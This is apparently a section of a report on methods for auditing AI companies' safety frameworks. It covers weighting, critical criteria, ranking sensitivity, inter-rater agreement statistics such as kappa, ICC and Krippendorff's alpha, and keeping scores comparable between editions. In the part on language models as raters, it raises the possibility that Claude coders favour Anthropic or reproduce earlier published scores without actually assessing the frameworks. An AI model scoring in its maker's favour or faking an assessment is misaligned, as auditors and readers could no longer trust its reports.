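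The weighting method can change the ranking. When the OECD tried several methods on the same index of countries' technological achievement, South Korea came second under the analytic hierarchy process, fourth under budget allocation and fifth under equal weights. The OECD wants the experts who set the weights to know the whole subject (a biodiversity index needs biodiversity experts, not ornithologists), and thinks ordinary voters should decide the top-level weights when these are political. A panel for safety frameworks shouldn't consist mainly of biosecurity specialists, and shouldn't include employees of the companies it affects.

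Most composite indices weight their components equally. This avoids most of the work of choosing weights, and nobody can accuse the auditor of adjusting them to favour a particular company. But equal weighting still treats every criterion as equally important, and it can hide the fact that nobody knows how much each one matters. Averaging the grades from a rubric that sets no weights, like that of Alaga and colleagues, also weights its criteria equally.

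The level of the tree at which the auditor applies equal weights also affects the scores. If all 65 of SaferAI's criteria counted equally, governance, which has 20 criteria, would rise from 25% of the total to 31%, and risk identification, which has nine, would fall to 14%. Anthropic would score 34.5% and OpenAI 30.2%, widening Anthropic's lead from about one point to more than four. An auditor who split a topic into more criteria would unintentionally give it more weight. Weighting the dimensions equally, as SaferAI does, avoids this problem and is a sensible default for an auditor without an expert panel.

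### When a good mark should not offset a bad one

A weighted average is compensatory, meaning a high mark on one criterion can make up for a low mark on another. Under SaferAI's weights, a company that dropped a pause policy scored at 50% would lose 1.6 points. It could regain them by raising the score for its board risk committee from 10% to 75%. Few people who worry about catastrophes would accept that trade, because a committee can't replace a promise to stop when the safeguards are too weak.

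A geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and then takes a root, makes it harder for a high score in one area to offset a low score in another. In the OECD's example, one country scores 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four indicators and another scores 6 on all of them. Both have an ordinary average of 6, but the first has a geometric mean of only 2.14. The geometric mean also gives companies more reason to fix their worst area, because the same improvement raises the overall score more there.

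Switching to the geometric mean would change which company comes first in SaferAI's ratings. Anthropic leads on the ordinary average of the four dimensions, with 34.3% to OpenAI's 33.3%. OpenAI leads on the geometric mean, with 33.0% to 32.4%, because its scores are more even. However, an auditor can only use the geometric mean on groups of criteria, because all twelve companies score 0% on at least two individual criteria and a single zero makes the geometric mean zero.

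The OECD also describes methods that allow no compensation. In one, the auditor compares two companies on each dimension and adds up the weights of the dimensions each company wins, ignoring the size of the gaps. Anthropic and OpenAI would tie, with two dimensions each, and Meta would beat Google DeepMind three to one. But Meta's one-point lead in risk identification would count as much as Google DeepMind's seven-point lead in risk treatment, which seems to discard too much information.

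Critical criteria are a better solution for safety frameworks. The auditor names a few criteria in advance, and failing any of them caps the overall rating. AMSTAR 2, a checklist for judging reviews of medical studies, has critical domains that work like this. To decide whether a criterion is critical, an auditor can ask whether a framework that failed it would be unacceptable even if it were excellent in every other way. Having a pause policy would probably count as critical under this test, but having an executive risk officer probably wouldn't.

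Requiring a minimum score on a single criterion can let a company qualify despite a very low score elsewhere. If companies needed at least 50% for their pause policy, only Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI would qualify, although xAI has the lowest score for risk treatment, at 5%. Setting a minimum for every dimension would prevent this. If that minimum were 10%, xAI would fail on treatment and Microsoft would fail on identification, with 7%. Amazon would pass, although its overall score of 18% is the same as Microsoft's.

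Under these rules, some individual marks have a large effect on the rating. G42 has 25% for its pause policy, one step below the required 50%, and a different rater might have given it 50%. The auditor should therefore use few critical criteria and write their anchors with particular care. It also makes sense to publish the uncapped average beside the capped rating, to show readers whether a company failed one essential test or did badly throughout.

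### How far the ranking depends on the weights

An auditor can test the weights by varying them and checking whether the companies' ranking changes. If risk treatment counts for 40% and the other three dimensions for 20% each, Google DeepMind scores 0.20 × 22 + 0.20 × 21 + 0.40 × 27 + 0.20 × 12 = 21.8. Meta scores 21.0 and falls behind. If governance counts for 10% and the others for 30% each, OpenAI scores 32.9 and overtakes Anthropic, which scores 31.3.

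Much smaller changes to the weights would also change the ranking. If the other dimensions share the remaining weight equally, Google DeepMind moves ahead of Meta once treatment counts for more than about 32%, and OpenAI moves ahead of Anthropic once governance counts for less than about 19%, a weight that nobody could confidently call worse than 25%.

One can test the whole ranking by giving two of the four dimensions a weight of 40% each and the other two 10% each. There are six ways to choose the pair, and the last column gives each company's best and worst rank across them.

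| Company | SaferAI's overall score | Range of ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 1–2 |
| OpenAI | 33% | 1–2 |
| G42 | 24% | 3–5 |
| Meta | 21% | 3–7 |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 3–7 |
| Microsoft | 18% | 4–9 |
| Amazon | 18% | 5–9 |
| xAI | 16% | 6–9 |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 7–9 |
| Magic | 11% | 10–11 |
| Naver | 10% | 10–12 |
| Cohere | 8% | 11–12 |

Anthropic and OpenAI always lead, and Magic, Naver and Cohere always come last. The seven companies in between change places so much that their order mostly reflects the weights. SaferAI can defend the claim that OpenAI's framework is stronger than Meta's, but not that Meta's is stronger than Google DeepMind's.

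Some conclusions hold under any weights for the four dimensions. OpenAI beats nine of the other eleven companies on all four, so no set of weights can put it below third. Eight companies do at least as well as Cohere on all four, so Cohere can't rank above ninth. These conclusions are worth publishing because a company can't dispute them by objecting to the weights.

An auditor can easily check six sets of weights by hand, and thousands with a computer. In the OECD's procedure, the computer draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each weight, divides each number by the sum of them all so that the weights add up to one, and recalculates every score. It repeats this 10,000 times. The auditor can then report each company's median rank and the range that contains, say, 90% of its ranks.

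For two companies scored on four dimensions, the share of weight sets in which each comes out ahead can be calculated exactly. Anthropic comes out ahead of OpenAI in 64% of the weight sets, and Meta ahead of Google DeepMind in 69%. These figures depend on how the computer draws the weights. If it draws evenly from all possible sets of weights, Anthropic's share falls to 57%. None of these percentages is the probability that one framework is better than the other.

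Random weights also include some that nobody would defend, such as 90% for governance. An auditor with an expert panel can do better by drawing from the experts' weights. The OECD does this in its worked example, picking one of 20 experts at random in each run. It also varies other choices at the same time, such as the formula for combining the scores and whether to leave out one of the indicators. For safety frameworks, the auditor should also vary the weights lower down the tree and switch between the ordinary average and the geometric mean.

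*Joint Research Centre (JRC) statistical audit of the 2025 Global Innovation Index* (Lagüera González, Ravanos and colleagues, 2025) describes similar tests on an index of innovation in different countries. The simulations varied the weights, the estimates for missing data and the degree of compensation. WIPO (2025), the United Nations agency that publishes the index, reports that every published rank fell within its simulated 90% interval. This is reassuring, but the test is not very demanding, because a wide interval will contain almost any rank. Meta's published fourth place, for example, lies within its range of third to seventh. Auditors should publish the ranges and group companies whose ranges overlap heavily.

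The simulation should also move some marks up or down by one step of the scale, because errors in the marks could easily matter more than the weights. Researchers compared rival ESG ratings, which score companies on environmental, social and governance issues, and found that differences in weights explained little of the disagreement.

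## Measuring and improving agreement between raters

Two careful raters can mark the same paragraph of a safety framework differently, and testing the weights doesn't detect this. For example, Google DeepMind's framework contains the phrase "may be updated if deemed necessary". One rater could treat that as a weak commitment and give it 25%, while another could treat it as no commitment and give it 0%. Stelling and colleagues concede that the line between "partially addressed" (25%) and "moderately addressed" (50%) isn't always clear.

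Inter-rater agreement is how closely raters' marks match when they score the same text independently. An auditor who measures it learns which criteria are too vague and how much of the gap between two companies' scores could be noise.

### The procedure

1. Train the raters on sample texts from outside the audit, such as superseded versions of frameworks, and have them compare their marks.
2. Have at least two raters score the real texts without seeing each other's marks.
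3. Compute the agreement between them.
4. Settle each disagreement through discussion or a third person, and write down the reason. This step is called adjudication.
5. Rewrite the anchors that caused the disputes, then rescore the affected criteria for every company.
6. Publish the agreement from step 3.

Auditors are most likely to get the last step wrong. They should calculate agreement from the marks raters gave before discussing their differences. After the discussion, raters agree on nearly everything, so the figure no longer shows how consistently they applied the criteria. The auditor also has to keep each rater's original marks. In *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (2026), a panel marked software vendors from 1 to 10, but the study didn't keep the individual marks, so nobody could calculate the panel's agreement afterwards.

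At least one rater should be someone who didn't help write the checklist. People who have argued over criteria for months share an understanding that may not be written down, and they will agree partly because of it. A newcomer's ratings show what the written anchors convey on their own. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes a trial of a rubric on eight alignment papers and calls the agreement among its own authors an in-group reliability check, not an external audit.

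When raters disagree, the first thing to suspect is the wording of the criteria. When Wang and colleagues scored companies against the White House commitments, they initially agreed on 363 of 480 marks, or 75.6%. They name vague wording as a core source of the disputes, and they wrote more specific criteria as disputes came up. *RubricBench* (2026), a study of rubrics for judging AI answers, had people pick the better of two answers using either human-written or model-written rubrics. Even people struggled when the rubrics were poor, and the study concludes that rubric quality was a bigger obstacle than the evaluator's reasoning.

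The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI companies each year on how much they disclose, offers a good pattern for an anchor. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gives each indicator a name, a short definition, notes on what would satisfy it and an example of a satisfactory disclosure. For a criterion on pausing, an auditor could also add a near miss, scoring "we will pause" at 75% and "we may consider pausing" at 25%.

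The auditor should test revised anchors on texts the raters haven't yet discussed, because raters who have just discussed a text will agree about it under the new anchor.

After adjudication, the Transparency Index sends the scores to the companies. In 2023 they had two weeks to object. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) reports that the 2024 exchange took several weeks of emails and video meetings. Companies can point out evidence that the raters missed, but they have little reason to point out a mark that is too high, so objections will mostly push scores up. The auditor should log the resulting changes separately from those the raters made among themselves.

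### Choosing a statistic

Percentage agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same mark. It is easy to understand, but it includes agreement that would have happened by luck. Two raters who each tick "absent" for a random 90% of items will agree about 82% of the time.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each mark. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

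The correction makes a big difference when few frameworks satisfy a criterion. Suppose two raters mark each of 100 items as present or absent.

| | Rater B: present | Rater B: absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: present | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Rater A: absent | 6 | 85 | 91 |
| Total | 9 | 91 | 100 |

They agree on 88 items, so p_o is 0.88. By chance, both would say "present" 0.09 × 0.09 of the time and "absent" 0.91 × 0.91 of the time, so p_e is 0.0081 + 0.8281 = 0.836. Kappa is therefore (0.88 − 0.836) / (1 − 0.836), or about 0.27.

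An auditor who published only the 88% would hide a serious problem. At least one rater thought 15 of the items were present, and the two agreed on just three of those. Kappa also has a weakness, because it depends on how often raters mark items as present. If the same raters had agreed on 44 present and 44 absent items and disputed 12, raw agreement would still be 88%, but kappa would be 0.76. It makes sense to publish raw agreement, kappa and the full table of counts, so that readers can see why the figures differ.

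Ratings of safety frameworks are lopsided on many criteria. For example, every company gets 0% on SaferAI's criterion for a quantified risk tolerance, so two raters would probably agree on it even if neither had any skill.

Marks in the first edition of *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) are more evenly split between 0 and 1 than in the invented example. Two researchers independently marked each of 1,000 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on 85.2%, less than in the invented example, but their kappa was 0.67 because they would have agreed on only about 55% by chance. The 75.6% agreement that Wang and colleagues achieved corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.5, if both scorers awarded the point about 53% of the time, in line with the final average.

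Raw agreement in the Transparency Index rose from 85.3% in 2024 to 89.4% in 2025. The raters may have improved, but Wan and colleagues also significantly changed the indicators, and the new ones may have been easier to score.

Ordinary kappa treats all disagreements as equally bad. That suits yes-or-no criteria, but on SaferAI's scale a dispute between 25% and 50% is much less serious than one between 0% and 100%. Weighted kappa gives each disagreement a penalty, adds the penalties up, and compares the total with what chance would produce:

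κ_w = 1 − (observed penalty / penalty expected by chance)

A common penalty for disagreement is the square of the distance between the two marks. The auditor must then choose how to measure distance, because SaferAI's seven marks (0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 and 100%) are unevenly spaced. If distance is measured in percentage points, a dispute between 0% and 100% is penalized 16 times as heavily as one between 25% and 50%. If it is measured in steps on the scale, the ratio is 36. Percentage points are the better choice here because the weighted average uses them. For letter grades without numerical values, counting steps is reasonable.

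The intraclass correlation, or ICC, treats marks as numbers and measures how much of their variation comes from real differences between the texts:

ICC(2,1) = V_texts / (V_texts + V_raters + V_residual)

V_texts is the variance between the texts, V_raters is the variance in how strict the raters are overall, and V_residual is the remaining variance. The 2 in ICC(2,1) refers to a model that treats the raters as a sample of possible raters and counts differences in strictness as disagreement. The 1 means the figure describes a single rater. ICC(2,k) describes the average of k raters, and its formula divides V_raters and V_residual by k.

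For example, suppose the standard deviations are 20 points for the texts' true quality, 10 for the raters' strictness and 15 for the remaining error. The ICC is then 400 / (400 + 100 + 225), or 0.55, for a single rater and 0.79 for the average of three. An auditor who publishes a panel's average grades should use ICC(2,k), but presenting it as the ICC for a single rater would exaggerate how well the panellists agree.

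An ordinary correlation coefficient is a poor measure of agreement between raters because it ignores differences in strictness. If one rater always scores 20 points lower than another, their correlation is still 1. *FrontierFinance* (2026), a benchmark of financial tasks for AI systems, reports correlations of 0.965 between its graders and a lead expert and 0.986 among the graders. These correlations would be just as high if one grader had been consistently harsh. In an audit where different people score different companies, such a grader would change the ranking.

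Krippendorff's alpha is the most flexible of these measures. It is 1 − D_o / D_e, where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of raters, with missing marks, and with any scale, as long as the auditor picks a definition of distance that matches the scale. Krippendorff requires an alpha of at least 0.667 for tentative conclusions. Rare positives are a problem for alpha too, and it is also about 0.27 for the 100 items above.

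| Statistic | Where it fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | Any scale, beside another statistic | Ignores chance |
| Cohen's kappa | Two raters, yes-or-no marks or unordered categories | Low when one mark is rare |
| Weighted kappa | Two raters, ordered marks | Depends on the penalties |
| Intraclass correlation | Two or more raters, numerical marks | Low when the texts barely differ |
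| Krippendorff's alpha | Any number of raters, any scale, missing marks | Low when one mark is rare |

For an audit that uses SaferAI's scale, weighted kappa or the interval version of alpha would be a sensible main figure. The auditor should also compute agreement for each criterion, at least roughly, because the overall figure can be good even when the raters hardly agree on a few criteria.

### What SaferAI and the Safety Index did

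At SaferAI, one researcher did the initial scoring of risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, and risk treatment, and a second did the same for risk governance. Two more people then reviewed all the scores for sound reasoning and for consistency between companies, and the team iterated until disagreements were minimal. Stelling and colleagues give no coefficient of agreement in their account of the method.

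An agreement statistic would also have been hard to calculate, because this procedure gives each criterion only one independent score. A reviewer who sees a score of 50% with a plausible explanation will probably let it stand, even if the same reviewer would have given 25% after reading only the framework's text. Review is good at catching errors and inconsistencies, but it provides little evidence of how a second rater would have scored the criterion.

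Dividing the work by subject also makes it harder to compare subjects. Governance has the highest peer ceiling, probably in large part because companies can borrow practices from older industries. But it was the only dimension the second researcher scored first. If that researcher was a little more generous, some of the difference would come from the rater, and the published scores can't rule this out. The two researchers could check by each scoring a sample of the other's criteria.

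Full double scoring would require another 780 judgements, which is a lot for a small organisation. Double scoring a fifth of them would require 156, and the auditor could draw the sample from every company and dimension and add any critical criteria. An outsider could also use the criteria and the frameworks to score a sample without looking at the published marks, then compare the two sets of scores.

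The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index has the opposite problem, since it had several independent raters but doesn't show how their grades differed. For the July 2026 edition, the Institute sent its evidence to seven reviewers on June 3. Each reviewer gave every company a letter grade in only the domains within their expertise. The Institute converted the letters into numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain. It then averaged the six domain scores to get each company's overall grade.

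The Institute publishes no range or standard deviation, so Anthropic's C+ could reflect seven people who all thought its practices were mediocre, or a panel that included both admirers and harsh critics.

Some of the index's rankings are so close that a small disagreement between reviewers could change them. Z.ai scored 0.88 and Alibaba Cloud 0.87. If one of the seven reviewers had raised Alibaba Cloud from an F to a D- in one domain, its overall score would have risen by 0.7 / (7 × 6), or about 0.017, which could have been enough to swap the two companies.

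The Institute could publish the spread of grades for each company and domain without naming the reviewers. Krippendorff's alpha would suit the panel because it can be calculated even when reviewers skip domains. The figure would need careful interpretation, because reviewers choose their own weights for the indicators, so two who agreed about all the evidence could still give different grades. The Institute acknowledges a tension between giving experts this discretion and keeping the grades consistent. If reviewers also gave each indicator a provisional mark, the Institute could see whether they disagree about the evidence or about how much each indicator matters.

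Whether averaging ratings is a good idea depends partly on why the raters disagree. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated AI responses about mental health. Their pooled ICC(2,1) was 0.269, so only about 27% of the variance in the ratings reflected real differences between the responses. Agreement was worst on boundaries and ethical disclaimers, where alpha was −0.203, meaning the experts agreed less than they would have by chance. The study attributes the disagreement to different clinical frameworks, not to carelessness.

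When experts split into opposing groups, the average of their marks describes a position that none of them holds. A panel on AI safety could easily split this way, for instance over whether it is responsible to build frontier models at all, and better anchors wouldn't resolve that disagreement. If the raters' written reasons show a disagreement of principle, the auditor should report each position and how many raters took it.

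### Surveys, Delphi studies and audits

Alaga and colleagues propose three ways of applying their grading rubric, each with a different balance between independence and discussion.

The cheapest method is a survey in which independent experts from government, academia and civil society grade each criterion, give reasons and state their main uncertainties. Alaga and colleagues would prefer more than 20 participants, though they doubt that so many qualified people will have the time. They suggest reporting the variance for each criterion as well as the average grade, which would improve on the Safety Index.

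The average grade is more precise when more experts contribute to it. If experts' grades have a standard deviation of one full letter, the standard error of the average is about 0.22 of a letter with 20 experts, 0.38 with seven and 0.71 with two. Even with 20 experts, a survey could not reliably distinguish two frameworks that differ by a fifth of a letter.

In a Delphi study, the experts first complete the same survey. They then receive the combined results and anonymous summaries of each other's reasons, discuss them in a workshop, and can change their grades. The organisers may repeat this until the group reaches a consensus. An expert who overlooked a clause on page 30 can learn about it from someone who noticed it. But experts may side with the most prominent person in the room instead of the best argument. Workshops also take a lot of coordination, and busy people drop out.

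Only the grades given before the workshop are independent, so agreement should be measured on those. The changes between rounds are worth publishing too. The discussion probably improved the grades if most changes followed a specific piece of evidence, but probably not if everyone moved towards one expert's grade without giving a new reason. Collecting the final grades privately would reduce the pressure to conform.

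The third method is an audit with inside access, in which the auditors can inspect financial documents and watch safety tests. It is expensive and depends on the company's cooperation, and confidentiality agreements may stop outsiders from repeating the scoring. In that case, it is especially important to publish how closely the auditors agreed, because readers have no other way to judge how much the grades depended on which auditors were hired.

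A group that scores public documents on a small budget could combine the first two methods. Two or three trained raters would score everything independently, and the group would bring in outside experts only for the disputed criteria.

### Language models as raters

Language models are attractive as raters because they can score 780 pairs of company and criterion quickly and repeatedly. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) is the most detailed test of model raters on safety frameworks. Zhu traced 710 commitments across framework versions and recorded which ones changed and whether the developers disclosed the changes.

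Each commitment received three codes. Materiality records whether the change alters what the commitment requires the developer to do. Outcome records whether the developer kept, strengthened, weakened, removed, relocated or added the commitment. Announcement status records whether the developer's own account of the revision identified the change fully, partly or not at all.

A Claude model did the first round of coding with Zhu's codebook, and Zhu adjudicated 244 of its rows. To test reliability, Zhu had the same model repeat the coding three times without seeing any earlier codes. Later, fresh copies of the model re-coded the disputed rows blind, and two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 commitments. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha for each comparison. For announcement status, it covers only the rows where all three answers were possible.

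| Comparison | Materiality | Outcome | Announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three re-runs with each other | 0.92–0.94 | 0.90–0.91 | 0.76–0.80 |
| Blind re-coding of 249 disputed rows, against Zhu's codes | 0.43 | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, against the final codes | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.59 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, against the final codes | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 with each other | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.79 |

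Models were very consistent about what had happened to a commitment. They were less consistent about whether a company had announced a change or only partly announced it, and the two models other than Opus 5.5 fell below Krippendorff's 0.667 threshold. Announcement status also had only 33 usable rows, so the 95% interval for Opus 5.5 ran from 0.30 to 0.82, which spans poor to good agreement.

The 0.43 illustrates the problem with lopsided marks. Raw agreement on materiality in the disputed rows was 93%, but 93% of those rows were material, so chance would have produced nearly as much agreement.

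Zhu's record also shows why it matters when agreement is measured. At first the re-runs matched the adjudicated announcement codes at only 0.69 to 0.71 across all rows. Zhu went back over every row where any re-run disagreed, had the models re-code those rows blind, and settled the remaining differences. These steps changed 125 announcement codes and raised agreement with the re-runs to 0.84 or 0.85. Zhu publishes both the earlier and later figures, as an auditor should. Some of the rise was inevitable, because Zhu had selected the rows to reconsider by their disagreement with the re-runs. The new codes may well be better, but the higher agreement isn't independent evidence that they are.

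High agreement between re-runs shows that a procedure is repeatable, but not that its codes are valid. A model that misclassifies "we aim to" as a firm promise will probably do so on every run, so its alpha will be high even though the code is wrong. Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 agreed with each other on announcement status much more than either agreed with Zhu's codes. They may have applied the codebook more accurately than Zhu did, or they may make the same mistake because they belong to the same model family. Independent human coders could help settle this, but the study had none. Zhu calls their absence the study's most consequential limitation and has released the materials so that others can do the coding.

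Checking quotations doesn't solve the problem either, because a rater can quote a sentence accurately and still misjudge what it commits the company to. Zhu verified every passage that the first pass quoted, 2,130 checks in all, which rules out invented text but not misreadings.

Models from different companies may agree less than repeated runs of one model. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI judged research plans against rubrics, with kappas ranging from 0.366 to 0.424 across fields. On the more objective items, kappa was about 0.57 to 0.63. These figures can't be compared directly with Zhu's because they come from 2025 models on a different task, but they suggest that an auditor shouldn't treat three runs of one model as three raters.

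Good anchors help model raters as well as human ones. *FrontierFinance* compared a model judge's grades with those of human experts and found a correlation of 0.204 without a structured rubric and 0.627 with one, which still leaves a lot of disagreement.

A model rater may also have a conflict of interest. Every model coder in Zhu's study was a Claude model made by Anthropic, which has more framework versions in the study than any other developer. The reliability figures couldn't show that Claude favoured Anthropic, because a preference shared by every Claude model would raise their agreement with each other. The bias could also run in the opposite direction if a model knows Anthropic's policy well from its training data and reads in details missing from the text.

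An auditor can test whether a model favours its own maker by having people score a sample from every company and checking whether the model scores its maker higher than they do. Using models from several developers would also help. Removing company names takes little effort and is worth trying, but a model may still recognise Anthropic's policy from a term like "ASL-3", the company's name for one of its safety levels.

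For now, a model is more useful as a second reader than as the only one. It can score every row independently, and people can then look closely at the rows where it disagrees with the human rater. Wan and colleagues did something similar when collecting evidence for the Transparency Index. AI agents helped them find information about companies' practices, but the team reviewed every piece by hand. Checking only disagreements misses rows where the person and the model make the same mistake, so the auditor should also recheck a random sample of the rows where they agree.

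### How errors in the marks reach the total

Mistakes on individual criteria partly cancel out in the overall score if they are independent. When the score is the average of n criteria, each with a random error of standard deviation σ, its standard error is σ / √n. With 65 criteria and a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard error is 15 / √65, or about 1.9 points.

The 15-point error is an assumption, since SaferAI hasn't published the data needed to estimate it, but it isn't unreasonably large. A rater who scored a bit more than a third of the criteria 25 points too high or too low, and the rest exactly right, would have an overall error of about that size.

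The error in the gap between two companies' totals is larger than the error in either total, because both are uncertain. It is 1.9 × √2, or about 2.6 points, so a gap has to exceed roughly 5 points before random error becomes an unlikely explanation at the usual 95% level. On this assumption, OpenAI's 33% is safely above G42's 24%, but random error could explain G42's lead over Meta (21%) and Google DeepMind (20%), and Microsoft's lead (18%) over NVIDIA (16%).

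Unequal weights make the total less reliable, because errors on a few heavily weighted criteria dominate. In general, the standard error is σ × √(Σw²), where w is each criterion's effective weight. If ten criteria carried 5% each and the other 55 shared the remaining half equally, the standard error would rise from 1.9 to 2.6 points.

Errors that point in the same direction are much worse. If a rater gives every company 5 points too many on every criterion, each total will be 5 points too high, and neither more criteria nor a second rater with the same habit will fix it. The ranking would stay the same because all the companies benefit equally, but it could change if the rater were generous to only one of them, perhaps because of past consulting work or a well-written introduction.

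Even slight correlations do a lot of damage. If the errors on any two criteria for the same company have a correlation of ρ, the standard error of the total becomes:

σ × √((1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n)

If the rating errors on 65 criteria have a standard deviation of 15 points and a correlation of 0.1 with one another, the standard error of the average score is 5.1 points, compared with 1.9 if the errors were independent. Adding more criteria could not reduce it below 4.7. With a standard error that large, rating errors could explain even OpenAI's nine-point lead over G42.

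One common cause is the halo effect, in which a rater's overall impression of a company influences every mark. *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* treats very similar marks across unrelated dimensions as a warning sign, though a company that takes safety seriously may really be good at several things. To limit the effect, raters can score one criterion for all twelve companies before moving on to the next, instead of scoring one whole framework at a time. They will still need to read each document in full beforehand, or they will miss commitments that appear in unexpected places.

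Averaging does not offset an error on a critical criterion, because one wrong mark can cap a company's whole rating. Auditors with little money for double scoring should spend it on these criteria first and choose a second rater from outside their own organisation, who is less likely to share their scoring habits.

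## Keeping scores comparable from one edition to the next

Readers of an audit's second edition will compare its scores with those in the first, which is fair only if nothing but the frameworks changed. Suppose a company scored 40% last year and 36% this year, after the auditor made the criteria stricter. The auditor then applies the new criteria to last year's text and gets 33%. The stricter criteria therefore lowered the score by 7 points and the company's revisions raised it by 3, so the published score fell by 4 even though the framework improved.

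Working this out requires the third score as well as the 40 and the 36, and the auditor has to go back and produce it.

### Why a score changes

A company's score may change between editions because the company rewrote its framework, which is the change most readers want to know about. The score may also change because the auditor added criteria, reworded anchors, changed weights or accepted different evidence. New raters may have done the scoring, or the same raters may have become stricter or more lenient, which is called rater drift. If grades are relative, a company's grade can also fall because a stronger company joined the audit.

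A company's rank depends on how other companies score, even when its own score does not. In the AI Safety Index of July 2026, the Future of Life Institute reports that Meta improved from sixth place to fourth. Meta's score did rise, from 1.10 to 1.32, but the scores of the companies just above it fell so far that Meta would have come fourth even with its old score.

Industry averages have a similar problem, because adding a company can change them. The average score in the index fell from 1.56 in December 2025 to 1.27 in July 2026, but about two-fifths of the fall came from adding Mistral, which joined in July with the lowest score, 0.33. Without Mistral, the July average is 1.39.

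### Separating the causes

1. Pin the version. Record the title, version number and date of every framework, keep a copy, and set one cut-off date for all companies.
2. Freeze the instrument before scoring starts, and give it an edition number.
3. Score the old texts again with the new instrument.
4. Mix the old texts with the new ones, so that raters don't know which is which.
5. Publish the old series and the new one side by side.

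Pinning the version can also mean choosing between documents, because a company can have more than one candidate. Stelling and colleagues scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025. Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework that December, but they kept the older document because it was more comprehensive. An auditor who switched to the Compliance Framework for the next edition could record a lower score for Anthropic even though the company had withdrawn nothing.

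Some companies also updated their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were still scoring. The team rescored the affected criteria and checked the other companies' scores for consistency. This kept the results current, but it rewards a company for revising its text at the right moment. A fixed cut-off date avoids that, but leaves the results slightly out of date when they are published.

An auditor who rewrites some criteria only has to rescore the old texts on those criteria. If ten of 65 criteria change, twelve frameworks need 120 new judgements instead of 780. Changing the weights requires no new judgements, because the auditor can recalculate the old totals from the old marks.

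The auditor can also do the reverse and score the new text with the old criteria. Say the company in the example gets 45% that way:

| | Old criteria | New criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Old text | 40% | 33% |
| New text | 45% | 36% |

The company gained 5 points by the old standard and 3 by the new one. Both figures are legitimate, and they differ because some of the company's revisions were in areas that count for less under the new criteria. Statisticians who measure inflation face the same choice when they decide whether to price last year's shopping basket or this year's. The diagonal comparison, from 40 to 36, is the one to avoid because it changes the text and the criteria at once.

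The auditor should leave the original 40% on the record, labelled with its edition. Some ESG raters have changed past scores, which prevents outsiders from checking what the raters claimed at the time.

### Detecting rater drift

The 7 points that the company lost may not all be due to the new criteria. Suppose today's raters apply the old criteria to the old text and get 38%, where last year's raters got 40%. Then 2 of the 7 points come from stricter raters and 5 from the criteria:

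−4 = 3 (text) − 5 (instrument) − 2 (raters)

Raters' standards can drift for good reasons. After reading twelve frameworks, a rater knows what a detailed pause policy looks like and is less impressed by a vague one. Some anchors make this drift worse. On SaferAI's scale, 90% requires "mastery of the subject" and 100% an "exemplary" implementation, and a rater's idea of an exemplary framework will probably become more demanding as frameworks improve. Ratings based on the checklist of specific elements that SaferAI attaches to each criterion should drift less, because the rater checks whether each element is present, such as a maximum acceptable risk for every domain.

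To measure drift in scoring, the auditor mixes some old texts in with the new ones and has raters score them again under the old criteria, without seeing the earlier marks. Raters who know a text is two years old may forgive its gaps, so the auditor should first remove the company's name, the version number and the dates. Raters will still recognise some texts, and they can date others from their content, such as a reference to California's 2025 law. Giving raters extracts for one criterion at a time makes the age harder to guess, although they could then miss a relevant commitment elsewhere in the document. Including one rater who never saw the audit's earlier edition also helps.

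Rescoring three old frameworks would be a useful test for drift. With 65 criteria each, they give 195 pairs of old and new marks. If each mark has an independent random error of 15 points, the difference within a pair has a standard deviation of about 21 points, and the average difference has a standard error of 21 / √195, or 1.5 points. The auditor could therefore detect drift of about 3 points. Correlated errors would make the test less sensitive.

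If the test shows drift, retraining the raters on the old examples and rescoring the criteria that drifted most is better than subtracting the average drift from every new score. Raters may have become stricter only about pause policies, for example, and subtracting the average would then wrongly change the scores on every other criterion.

A language model that never changes would not drift, and Zhu's repeated runs show that a model can be very consistent with itself. But developers retire their models, so the auditor eventually has to switch. Running the old and new models on the same texts before the switch shows how far their scores differ. However, the newer model may have been trained on the published scores for the old frameworks and could reproduce them without assessing the frameworks.

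### The AI Safety Index since 2024

The Safety Index, now in its fourth edition, has the longest series of any audit that covers frameworks. For the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), seven experts graded six companies. Hardin's *Major AI Companies Have 'Significant Gaps' in Safety Measures* (2024) lists the companies as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI. Later editions added DeepSeek in July 2025, Alibaba Cloud in December 2025 and Mistral in July 2026. The 2024 letter grades in the table come from United Nations University's *AI Safety Alert Tech Giants Fail Crucial Safety Test*.

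| Edition | Companies | Reviewers | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 6 | 7 | C | D+ | D+ | D- |
| July 2025 | 7 | 6 | C+ (2.64) | C (2.10) | C- (1.76) | D (1.23) |
| December 2025 | 8 | 8 | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.08) | D (1.17) |
| July 2026 | 9 | 7 | C+ (2.66) | C (2.28) | C (2.01) | F (0.65) |

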